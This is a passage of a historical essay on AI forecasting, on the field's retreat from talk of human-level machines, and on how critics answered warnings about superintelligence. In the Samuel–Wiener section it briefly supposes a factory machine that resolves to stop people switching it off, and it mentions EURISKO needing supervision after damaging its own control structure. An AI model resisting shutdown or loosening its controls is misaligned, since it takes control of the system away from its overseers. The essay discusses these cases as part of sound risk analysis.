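The field's earliest scientists made five forecasts of human-level machines before 1971, or one every three years from the Dartmouth workshop. After that, the rate fell to one every seven years. Eight forecasts are too few for a reliable rate, but there were far more AI researchers in 1985 than in 1965, so the number of forecasts per researcher probably fell by a lot.

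The search could easily have missed some forecasts. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) compiled the original collection and did much of the work without access to the original texts. Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that weren't in it, and he suspects more reading would turn up many others. He also thinks searchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set.

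The collection also leaves out anyone who discussed superhuman machines without giving a date. The mathematician Jack Schwartz had little faith in the AI of his day, but he wrote seriously about such machines in 1987, in the middle of the supposed silence. That same year he took over DARPA's computing office, and the agency's spending on basic AI research soon fell. In a passage quoted in Nilsson's (2010) history of the field, Schwartz wrote that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, the first successes might lead swiftly to "artificial superintelligences". He also described the fear that dictators would use robot armies and police forces that needed few human members.

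### What researchers answered when someone asked them

In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer (figures are rounded). About 59% therefore still expected human-level machines by 2022, even though Simon's chess deadline had passed five years before the poll.

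In 1972, Michie also asked researchers about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Many researchers were evidently willing to admit to this worry, at least on a questionnaire.

The next poll useful for comparison took place in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. According to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the organisers asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the respondents, 41% said "more than 50 years" and another 41% said "never". The remaining 18% expected it within fifty years, compared with 59% in 1972.

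Some of the difference must come from the wording. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a harder standard than adult human intelligence, and someone might answer "never" just because they think computers will never have feelings. The published results for 1972 have no "never" category. The people at an anniversary conference may also have differed from Michie's respondents in other ways. But the gap is large, and it suggests that much of the silence was sincere, since anyone who had been hiding their optimism could have revealed it in this poll with almost no risk.

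But silence can also produce doubt. A student who enters a field where nobody mentions the original goal may conclude that the experts have good reasons for dropping it, even if each expert is only following the others.

In 2011 and 2012 the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers and others about the future of AI, and his interviews supply 23 of the 65 forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection. Nils Nilsson had written in his history of AI that he wouldn't predict a date for human-level machines, except that it would probably fall in this century. He did give numbers when Kruel asked, though he changed the question to when AI would be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

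Another of Kruel's interviewees, the computer scientist David Plaisted, declined to give a date because human-level intelligence always seems to arrive later than people think it will. He said he had no idea how long it would take, so he wasn't concealing a forecast.

### On the border of respectability

The best testimony from the period is a 1976 article by Drew McDermott, who chaired the "AI winter" panel eight years later. He wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and that many critics thought it had crossed that border.

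McDermott attacked his colleagues' bad habits, especially giving programs names that overstated what the programs could do. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may persuade himself that it understands something. McDermott thought the General Problem Solver should have had a dull technical name, because its actual name had caused much needless excitement. He added that most AI researchers were responsible people and that other fields probably had equally bad faults.

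He was telling researchers to describe their programs honestly, which they could do without giving up the goal of human-level machines. The word "always" also matters, because if AI had been on the border of respectability from the beginning, missed deadlines can't have been the original cause, though they may have made its position worse.

Some critics judged AI by standards unrelated to deadlines. Around 1981 Nilsson asked the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra what he thought of AI. In *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, Dijkstra called automatic theorem proving "a respectable branch of AI" because a formal proof is an undeniably solid result, but said this was about the best he could say. He dismissed the work on games and recognition because it hadn't taught people to use their own minds better. A young researcher who wanted the approval of someone like Dijkstra had good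 reason to work on theorem proving and avoid talking about artificial minds.

AI meanwhile became an ordinary part of computer science, as Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM. In 1968 the ACM's first model curriculum listed AI as an optional advanced course and called it "essentially descriptive". By 1988 a task force had named AI and robotics as one of the subject's nine core areas, and researchers had a respectability that they could lose.

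Nilsson complained that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". They told him that people used to criticise AI for its "flossiness", and that the field shouldn't risk its good name now that it had made solid progress. He thought this led them to work on aids to human thought and neglect machines with human-level intelligence. Bostrom quotes Nilsson in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website, and says that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston made similar complaints.

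This is the most direct evidence of a stigma, because Nilsson heard the motive from the researchers themselves. But he didn't name them or say how many there were. He and the other three were also veterans who wanted the field to return to the goals of their youth, and they may have mistaken younger researchers' disagreement for timidity. Bostrom writes only that there "may" be a residual effect of the field's early history.

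The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, linked the caution more directly to the failed forecasts. He wrote in 1993 that AI researchers seemed to have learned not to exaggerate as the founders had in the 1960s, and that some older researchers had warned younger ones against exaggerating during the expert systems boom. If researchers stopped giving dates because their earlier dates were wrong, they were learning from experience, and we don't need a stigma to explain their caution.

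### New names for the work

In 1984, McDermott described a worst case for AI in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." British officials had already chosen the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" in 1982, and Haigh writes that promoters of "expert systems" often presented that name as a less controversial alternative to AI. After companies lost patience with expert systems, neither name helped much in raising money.

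In October 2005 John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported that, at AI's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as wild-eyed dreamers. This is evidence that the name carried a stigma, and "dreamers" suggests that the old ambitions were part of the problem. But Markoff was looking back at a period that he thought was ending. Many of the people who avoided the term were also building ordinary commercial software, so a less embarrassing label may also have been more accurate.

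Other researchers avoided the name "AI" because, as Haigh explains, symbolic AI had taken it over by the 1970s. People who worked on neural networks used names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" instead. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and Winston's rival textbook didn't mention them. Neural network researchers would have needed another name even if AI had had an excellent reputation. The number of papers on "machine learning" is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers avoided the name "AI" because of the failures of the 1960s.

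The goal also got a new name. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper about the dangers of new military technologies, but it attracted little notice. In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book on machines with broad intelligence, and his former colleague Shane Legg suggested the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book appeared in 2007.

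According to Nilsson, Goertzel's research institute used the term to stress how its aims differed from those of most mainstream AI, which dealt with very specialised abilities. In 1956 AI's founders had used "artificial intelligence" for the broad goal as well as for particular programs. By the 2000s, people who wanted to discuss the broad goal apparently felt they had to add a word to that name.

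Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2020 he recalled in *MIT Technology Review* that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the lunatic fringe, and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes when he and his partners started the company in 2010. He is a useful witness because he was there, but he was speaking after DeepMind had become famous, and founders of successful companies tend to enjoy remembering how many people doubted them. The skepticism also hadn't kept him from finding investors and colleagues by 2010.

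### Researchers who kept the original goal

Allen Newell, one of the four founders, never gave up on human-level machines. In the early 1980s he and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began Soar, a single program structure meant for every kind of task. When Soar could not determine its next step, it treated that as a new problem to solve first, and it stored the solution as a rule for later use. Nilsson reports that its developers hoped it would cover the full range of tasks that people expect of an intelligent agent, from routine to extremely difficult. They and others described Soar in several hundred articles.

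Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge, had similar ambitions and generous support from American companies. Edward Feigenbaum, who was known for narrow expert systems, wrote in 2003 that computational intelligence was "the manifest destiny of computer science". Waltz, who had published one of the three forecasts, became president of the American AI association in 1997, so his colleagues had either forgotten his forecast or didn't hold it against him.

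Nilsson argued for the old goal of human-level machines in the association's magazine. In *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995), he wrote that AI had moved from general programs to specialised ones but was beginning to move back. Ten years later he published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, and he seems to have expected the reaction in its title. He proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He wanted researchers to build one system that could learn these jobs, not a separate program for each. The return to general programs was slow, however. In the same issue, Cohen (2005) observed in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that no one in AI claimed to cover anything like the range of abilities that Turing's test demands.

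People outside the universities could be bolder. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software designer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In March 2005 Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from handheld computers, helped found a company to reach human-level AI through neuroscience, and newspapers across America carried the announcement. Kassan used it to introduce *A.I. Gone Awry*, an attack in *Skeptic* magazine on the whole quest for human-level AI, which the headline called futile. Kassan also reminded readers that computer scientists and futurists had been promising such machines for decades.

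Some people did speak of human-level machines during these decades, but most of them were famous, secure or rich enough to withstand some ridicule. We can infer little from their example about a graduate student who needed a job. Records of what happened to students who proposed dissertations on the subject in 1990 would help, but hardly anyone seems to have collected them.

### Sponsors and hard problems

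Nilsson had a simpler explanation for part of the change. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" His answer, that it was supposed to be general-purpose, seldom satisfied people with particular problems to solve. Sponsors could ask this question without having heard any forecast, and researchers who wanted funding would learn to describe specific uses, such as welding or warehouse work.

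For many years, DARPA preferred to fund narrower projects rather than systems with broad abilities. In the 2000s it began paying for a software assistant that could learn from its user, and it called this its first broad programme on cognitive systems since the 1980s. For about fifteen years before that, researchers who proposed broader systems therefore had one less sponsor to approach.

Researchers also had little reason to speculate about when robots would surpass people, because even basic problems, such as getting a robot to recognise a cup, were very hard. Bart Selman of Cornell points out in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman) that researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that a machine would somehow receive a description of its surroundings, but robots couldn't really see or hear. In his view, even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a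 desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, drove around "blind".

A few researchers rejected the goal of human-level machines on principle. According to Nilsson, Pat Hayes and Ken Ford thought AI had no more need to copy people than aeroplanes have to copy birds. Programs already did better than people at some tasks, so human ability was in some ways too modest a target, and they remarked that "human cognition is not in short supply". They objected because they thought the founders had chosen the wrong thing to forecast, not because the early forecasts embarrassed them.

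Brooks (2018) thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field for its first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard. Together with his 1991 remark, this suggests that many people entered AI for a goal they then rarely mentioned. A stigma could explain this, but so could the narrower focus of everyday research. An astronomer who entered the field hoping to find life on other planets may spend thirty years publishing measurements of dust.

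### The 2009 panel on long-term futures

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to study the long-term future of the field. Their topics included the prospect that computers would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence, according to AAAI's summary. In a fuller description, AAAI said the group was asked to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties and to consider whether policies should constrain machines that act on their own.

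The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. Its findings appeared that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The panelists were skeptical overall of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They still thought it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected failures.

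Judging by this report, the subject was not taboo. The head of the field's main association had put superhuman machines on the agenda, and some well-known researchers spent months on the panel's questions. But they attributed the idea to other people. Horvitz and Selman traced public fears to novels and films, and named Kurzweil as the leading example of the optimists. They didn't mention that Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had all warned about machines that people might be unable to control. A reader could easily have concluded that no serious computer scientist had ever had this worry.

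The panel's advice was also slightly inconsistent. One group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Yet some panelists said researchers still needed to define "intelligence explosion" properly, and expected technical work to help them understand how likely one was. Doing at least some of that work before reassuring anybody would have made more sense. The interim report gave no probability, no date and no explanation of why the scientists felt comfortable.

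Horvitz and Selman mentioned past disappointment only in passing. They contrasted the urgency of genetics in 1975 with the "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" of AI, and wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, given the hopes of earlier years. That pace was a fair reason to expect superhuman machines to take longer, but it had little bearing on whether people could control one if it arrived.

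Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, was blunter in his later slides. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI, and that panelists had felt they were too alarmist and "perhaps 'over-hyped'". This is close to the credibility discount, but he didn't say that anyone had compared the warnings with the founders' forecasts. The panelists may have distrusted the warnings because they came from outsiders and resembled films, or because the panelists' own systems were so limited. Most probably had some mixture of these reasons.

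### How the silence ended

In slides from about five years after the panel, Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. More of them now saw human-level AI as approaching, though they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. Horvitz had also expanded the panel's one-year exercise into a century-long project, which he presented in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014).

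Selman attributed the change mainly to progress in perception. After more than fifty years of research, machines were starting to see and hear, and researchers could connect perception to their existing methods for planning and reasoning. He also mentioned commercial interest on an unprecedented scale from companies such as Google and Facebook. Talk about human-level machines became more respectable as the systems improved, though nobody had restored the credibility of the old forecasts. We would expect this pattern if much of the earlier silence had come from honest doubt.

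The improvement came largely from neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but putting them to work took far more data and computers several orders of magnitude more powerful. Selman noted that the field hadn't predicted this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He counted their success as evidence for the "hardware hypothesis", the idea that progress in AI depends heavily on raw computing power. He credited the hypothesis to Moravec, who had based his forecasts on computing power when hardly anyone else in the field was publishing forecasts.

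## Were warnings dismissed because earlier forecasts had failed?

Sometimes they were, but most people who dismissed warnings about superhuman machines gave other reasons. Dreyfus used Simon's failed forecasts against a warning from Minsky in 1972, while Lighthill used old failures only against promises. Other critics have said that:

- superhuman machines are impossible, or too remote to matter
- machines have no will of their own
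- the people who warn have something to gain from alarm
- other harms matter more

### Samuel against Wiener

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used Arthur Samuel's checkers program as the example in his warning. Samuel, of IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. He added that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (reprinted in shortened form in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

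Wiener had already rejected this argument in the article Samuel was answering, where he complained that critics "pooh-poohed" the dangers because they assumed a machine could produce nothing original. Samuel had given his program the rules of checkers and a method of learning, and it beat him with moves he hadn't supplied.

Samuel was right that a machine's goals come from people, but Wiener worried that people would give it the wrong ones. Suppose a company tells a very capable machine to keep a factory running at full output. The machine might work out that people could switch off the power, and adopt the subsidiary goal of stopping them. The programmer would be horrified by that goal, but it follows from the instruction he wrote. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions covers exactly this case, so his argument does little to show that the machine would be safe.

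Interviewed for the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), Samuel accepted that programs would one day change their own rules and design more powerful machines. But he said people would first have to show them how, which would require people to understand still more, so people would stay on top. He allowed one possible exception, an artificial brain complex enough to act independently, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

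Burck also estimated that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total is right only if each of the brain's 10 billion cells (Burck's figure) connects to every other. But Burck's article gives an average of 100 connections per cell, which would put the cost at about $10.5 billion, less than half of what the United States spent on landing men on the moon.

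Samuel also assumed that people would have to understand a machine's thinking before they could build it. Today's programmers train large networks whose workings they only partly understand, so they can build machines they don't know how to fully control. Samuel thought this was almost impossible.

None of these objections relied on a failed forecast. Simon's ten-year chess prediction still had three years to run in 1964, and Burck reported that Simon stood by it. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, which also carried an interview with Wiener, MIT computer scientist Robert Fano raised the related objection that a computer, like a knife, is dangerous only in the hands of an irresponsible person. But Wiener was worried about machines that learn, which knives can't do.

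Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in comments on an older paper by Wiener, writing that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel based this judgment on the good that computers had done, not on any failure of the machines to improve. The chess deadline and several others had passed by then, but he did not mention them. He said that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, and that recent progress would have made Wiener more afraid.

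### Shannon's bridge

In 1963 Claude Shannon, unimpressed by existing machines, called a machine takeover a bridge that people might never have to cross. He probably wasn't dismissing the idea because earlier forecasts had failed. In other parts of the same article, quoted by Muehlhauser, Shannon wrote that prophecies about technology are usually "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years.

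Shannon seems to have kept roughly this view. In a 1989 interview reprinted in Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he said he thought machines could think but doubted they "would take over".

Early audiences had several other reasons to neglect the danger. Many people who worried about computers were thinking of jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as a hot topic for the press, social scientists and politicians in the mid-twentieth century, and Burck wrote that unemployment was the fear that bothered columnists. The machines of the time were also plainly weak, and people had nuclear war to worry about. Films and novels had made robot revolts familiar but hard to take seriously. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complains that people still fit complex new ideas into familiar clichés, and that many feel they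 have to mention science fiction when discussing the future of machine intelligence. Any of these reasons would have been enough to keep most people from studying Good's papers, even if Simon had never made a prediction.

### Critics of *Superintelligence*

Warnings reached a much larger audience after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk recommended the book, and Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking also said they were worried. Their critics could cite more than half a century of AI forecasts.

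Edward Geist, a historian and nuclear security fellow at Stanford, drew most fully on that history in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (Transcend Media Service, 2015), a review first published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He recounted Simon's 1957 speech and the General Problem Solver, and wrote that Bostrom's idea of superintelligence rests on "similar discredited assumptions about the nature of thought".

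Geist did more than say that AI researchers had been wrong before. He argued that their failures had taught them two things about intelligence:

1. A program's power comes mainly from its knowledge, and almost any method of inference will do. A machine therefore can't become superintelligent just by improving how it reasons.
2. Adding knowledge has a cost. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had shown that even simple languages for storing knowledge can take exponential time to answer a query in the worst case. The more a machine knows, the longer it may need to use what it knows.

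If these lessons hold for every kind of machine, the old failures are good evidence against an intelligence explosion. But people face the same hard problems and get by with shortcuts that usually work. Geist himself accepted that the technical hurdles he described don't prevent human-level AI. A machine that used similar shortcuts, with more memory and a thousand times the speed, could far outperform people without solving the worst cases of these problems.

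One of Geist's examples has since been partly tested. Bostrom had borrowed a scenario from Yudkowsky in which a machine solves the protein folding problem and goes on to build tiny weapons. Geist thought this strained credulity, because even a brilliant machine would have to go through a long process of research and development. Nobody has built the weapons, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins very accurately. It did no experiments of its own and learned from about 170,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over several decades. AlphaFold solved much of the problem sooner than a reader of Geist might have expected, though Geist was right about how much it would depend on existing knowledge.

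Geist's best historical example weakens his conclusion. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, who later began Cyc, wrote EURISKO, a program that could change its own concepts and its rules for finding new rules. It designed a fleet for a spaceship wargame and won the American championship in 1981. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a completely different strategy. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win because he had to weed out the program's many stupid ideas. He also had to supervise it because it could damage its own control structure, and he eventually limited its ability to modify itself.

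Geist inferred that a machine that keeps inventing new concepts will probably change its own goals too, perhaps towards surviving and reproducing. He used this to argue against Bostrom's hope of giving machines goals that stay friendly. It is a serious objection to that plan, but anyone who accepts it has more reason to fear such machines.

Geist also had an objection that didn't depend on the history of failed forecasts. He thought talk of superintelligence distracted people from existing dangers, and he was more worried that ordinary AI would increase the risk of nuclear war, for example by helping drones find submarines.

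Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, put more weight on how far off superhuman machines were and on AI's lack of a will. His advice in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) was "relax. Chill." He thought worried people had misunderstood recent progress and how far researchers were from machines with intentions of their own. "None of our AI systems have any intentionality", he said in a video that The Robot Report quoted. He didn't claim superhuman machines were impossible, and according to Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared*, he said things could be different "in hundreds of years".

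In an essay about mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI, Brooks (2017) referred to the "hysteria" over existential threats and to "chicken little" calls for regulating research. He used the earlier failed forecasts to make a careful argument about timing, writing that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were probably doing so again, but that they were probably underestimating it in the long term.

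Others relied almost entirely on the argument that superhuman machines were far off. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project that grew out of Horvitz's panel, came out in 2016. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and described superhuman robots as not on the horizon and probably not even possible.

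People outside the field also complained that other harms matter more. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. He recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* that most of the people he talked to there wanted to discuss AI. He wrote an article for *Vox* about his fear that speculation about a machine nobody had built would draw the movement away from poor people and suffering animals. After ChatGPT appeared, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argued in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023) that the real threat was to people's sense of what it is to be human.

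Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, compared AI with other alleged dangers rather than with earlier AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat*, he listed things that people have called existential threats, from asteroids to Vladimir Putin, and described fear of AI as a version of a very old myth about people playing God. His list is weak evidence, because an asteroid really could kill everyone. Shermer also thought most prophecies of doom wrongly assume that a computer would have human nature. A reply in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pointed out that writers on AI safety constantly warn against this assumption.

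| Critic | Year | Main reasons | Used failed AI forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel | 1960 | Machines have no will | No |
| Shannon | 1963 | Remote, and may never happen | No |
| Dreyfus | 1972 | Failed forecasts; limits of digital computers | Yes |
| Brooks | 2014–2017 | Remote; machines have no intentions | Yes, briefly |
| Geist | 2015 | Lessons of early AI; nuclear dangers matter more | Yes |
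| Ng | 2015 | Remote | No |
| Matthews | 2015 | Speculative; poverty and animals matter more | No |
| Authors of the One Hundred Year Study | 2016 | Remote, and probably impossible | No |
| Shermer | 2017 | Old myth; false comparison with human nature | No |

Three of these nine critics cited failed AI forecasts, and all three also made other arguments. The table therefore gives little evidence that people usually rejected warnings by pointing to old predictions. But nine famous critics aren't a representative sample, and some of those who said superhuman machines were far off may have thought so partly because of the failed forecasts.

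### Where the argument from remoteness goes wrong

Critics who call superhuman machines impossible or remote argue that machines nobody can build can't hurt anyone, so the warnings about them are as unfounded as the promises. Geist drew this conclusion when he wrote that "both the peril and the promise of artificial intelligence have been greatly exaggerated." The argument is valid if the machines are impossible, but if they are only remote, it depends much more on how remote they are and how sure anyone can be of that.

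The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the question with a survey. He published the results in *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). He had asked fellows of the American AI association when they thought researchers would achieve superintelligence, and 80 of them (41%) answered. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

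- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That figure includes both people who expected it in 2050 and people who thought it would never come.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the main AI textbook, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised to find himself counted among those who saw no threat. In a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. Etzioni had also asked only about dates. Bostrom had asked the hundred most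 cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level machines, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 of the hundred answered, so Bostrom's survey wasn't strong evidence about experts in general either.

Dafoe and Russell stressed that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an early date, as he had said in his book. They also claimed that, to their knowledge, Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had never said that superintelligent AI was imminent. This is too generous to Good, who guessed in 1962 that it would arrive in 1978. Their case would have been stronger if they had admitted that some of the people who gave warnings had been badly wrong about dates, and explained why the warnings might still be right.

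The One Hundred Year Study went from "not soon" to "probably never" in a single sentence. Russell criticised this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The comparison is a little unfair, since a researcher can do valuable work without believing in the field's grandest goal, as Lighthill wanted British researchers to do. But the study should have given any evidence it had that superhuman machines were impossible.

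It is also a mistake to conclude that a remote danger needs no preparation, unless preparation is quick. Suppose people would need 20 years to learn how to control a superhuman machine. Someone who is certain that the machine is 60 years away can wait 40 years before starting. But someone whose best guess is 60 years, and who sees a 10% chance that it will arrive within 20, has up to a 10% chance of being too late even if they start now. Dafoe and Russell similarly argued that it would have been wrong to ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. In answer to Ng, Russell wrote that people are already trying to build superhuman machines, so a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe there.

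A better argument for waiting than Ng's or Etzioni's is that it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. Safety rules written in 1965 for programs like the General Problem Solver would have been little help with a modern neural network. This is a good reason to put off detailed engineering, but it doesn't apply to more general work, such as finding out how people can specify what they really want. Wiener described that problem in 1960, and Dafoe and Russell noted that nobody had solved it.

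According to Inverse, Etzioni called it reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. In a later article he suggested watching for signs that human-level AI was getting close, like the canaries that miners used to detect gas. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists his signs, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success on limited versions of Turing's test. The poster objected that researchers would have to solve some safety problems before anyone could use such cars and doctors, though those solutions might not work for more general machines.

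Warning signs like Etzioni's are useful only if they appear early enough for people to act. Since he wrote, language models have come to do very well on one of his limited tests, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Anyone who adopted his policy of watching for such signs should be at least somewhat more worried now.

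### Warnings as marketing

One of Etzioni's respondents called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats to humanity, according to BioEdge. The same person compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for quoting the comparison.

The suspicion about motives became much more common after 2022, when companies that sold AI also began to warn about it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise wonders from AI and people who predict doom promote the same idea, that the technology is enormously powerful and inevitable. They think such talk makes ordinary software look impressive and draws attention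 away from harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and bad working conditions.

Grba (2025) writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have tended to make bold predictions since the field began, partly because its basic ideas are vague and partly because people are tempted to exploit the turmoil around AI. On this view, the early forecasts are evidence of a habit, and the warnings are the latest example of it. Readers who accept this will discount the warnings even if they come from new people with new methods.

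A company's warnings about its own AI deserve less weight because it can gain from them, since a machine described as dangerous also sounds capable. This is no reason to discount warnings from people without that interest. Turing, Wiener and Good gave much the same warnings and had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of today's neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Few industries advertise by claiming that their products might kill everyone, and a company that does so risks being regulated.

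Skeptics may have interests too, as Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in a 2018 paper on superintelligence skepticism as a political tool. Tobacco and oil companies had paid people to spread doubt about the harm their products did, and Baum thought AI companies might do the same to avoid regulation. He expected this to work well because the subject is uncertain and honest skeptics are easy to find. He added that most skepticism at the time appeared honest. An audience that discounts claims for self-interest therefore has to do so for both sides, and it still has to assess the arguments.

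### The release of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on social media that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. Under those narratives, he said, one leading system would improve itself and rapidly leave its rivals behind. Instead, several companies had systems of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been harmful and was now effectively proven wrong.

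Here officials used an allegedly failed forecast against people who were warning about superhuman machines, which is a nearly pure case of the credibility discount. But it is hard to say which forecast had failed. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, had appeared only four months earlier and predicted runaway improvement in 2027. Sacks was judging a prediction before its date, as Dreyfus had done in 1965 with Simon's. One disappointing product was some evidence against very rapid progress, but it was weak evidence about the next two years, and AI systems kept improving quickly.

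Some of those who had given warnings did have to defend themselves. That December, Hinton, Russell and others told the journalist Garrison Lovely that they were still worried. They mainly argued, as Dafoe and Russell had in their reply to Etzioni, that the danger doesn't depend on whether the machines come in two years or in twenty. This is a good answer for people who had never relied on an early date, but a weaker one for people who had used a date of 2027 to demand immediate action.

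Opponents of restraint had meanwhile begun to argue that it could make the US lose the AI race to China, an argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen used nearly every kind of argument against restraint. He wrote that AI is code, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, that some of those calling for rules would profit from them, and that the greatest risk was that China would win. In February 2025 the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety wouldn't win the future of AI. That July, the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

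The argument that America must stay ahead of China is hard to reconcile with the argument that superhuman machines are remote. If they are centuries away, it hardly matters which country is ahead in building them. Sacks could use both arguments because he meant a race over useful and profitable AI that stays under human control. But someone who says that America must reach superintelligence before China has accepted that it is possible and probably near. That person can't use Simon's failed forecasts to dismiss a warning, and needs to explain why a Chinese lead would be worse than losing control of the machine.

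### People who changed their minds

Some who once thought the danger was remote have said they were wrong. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did.

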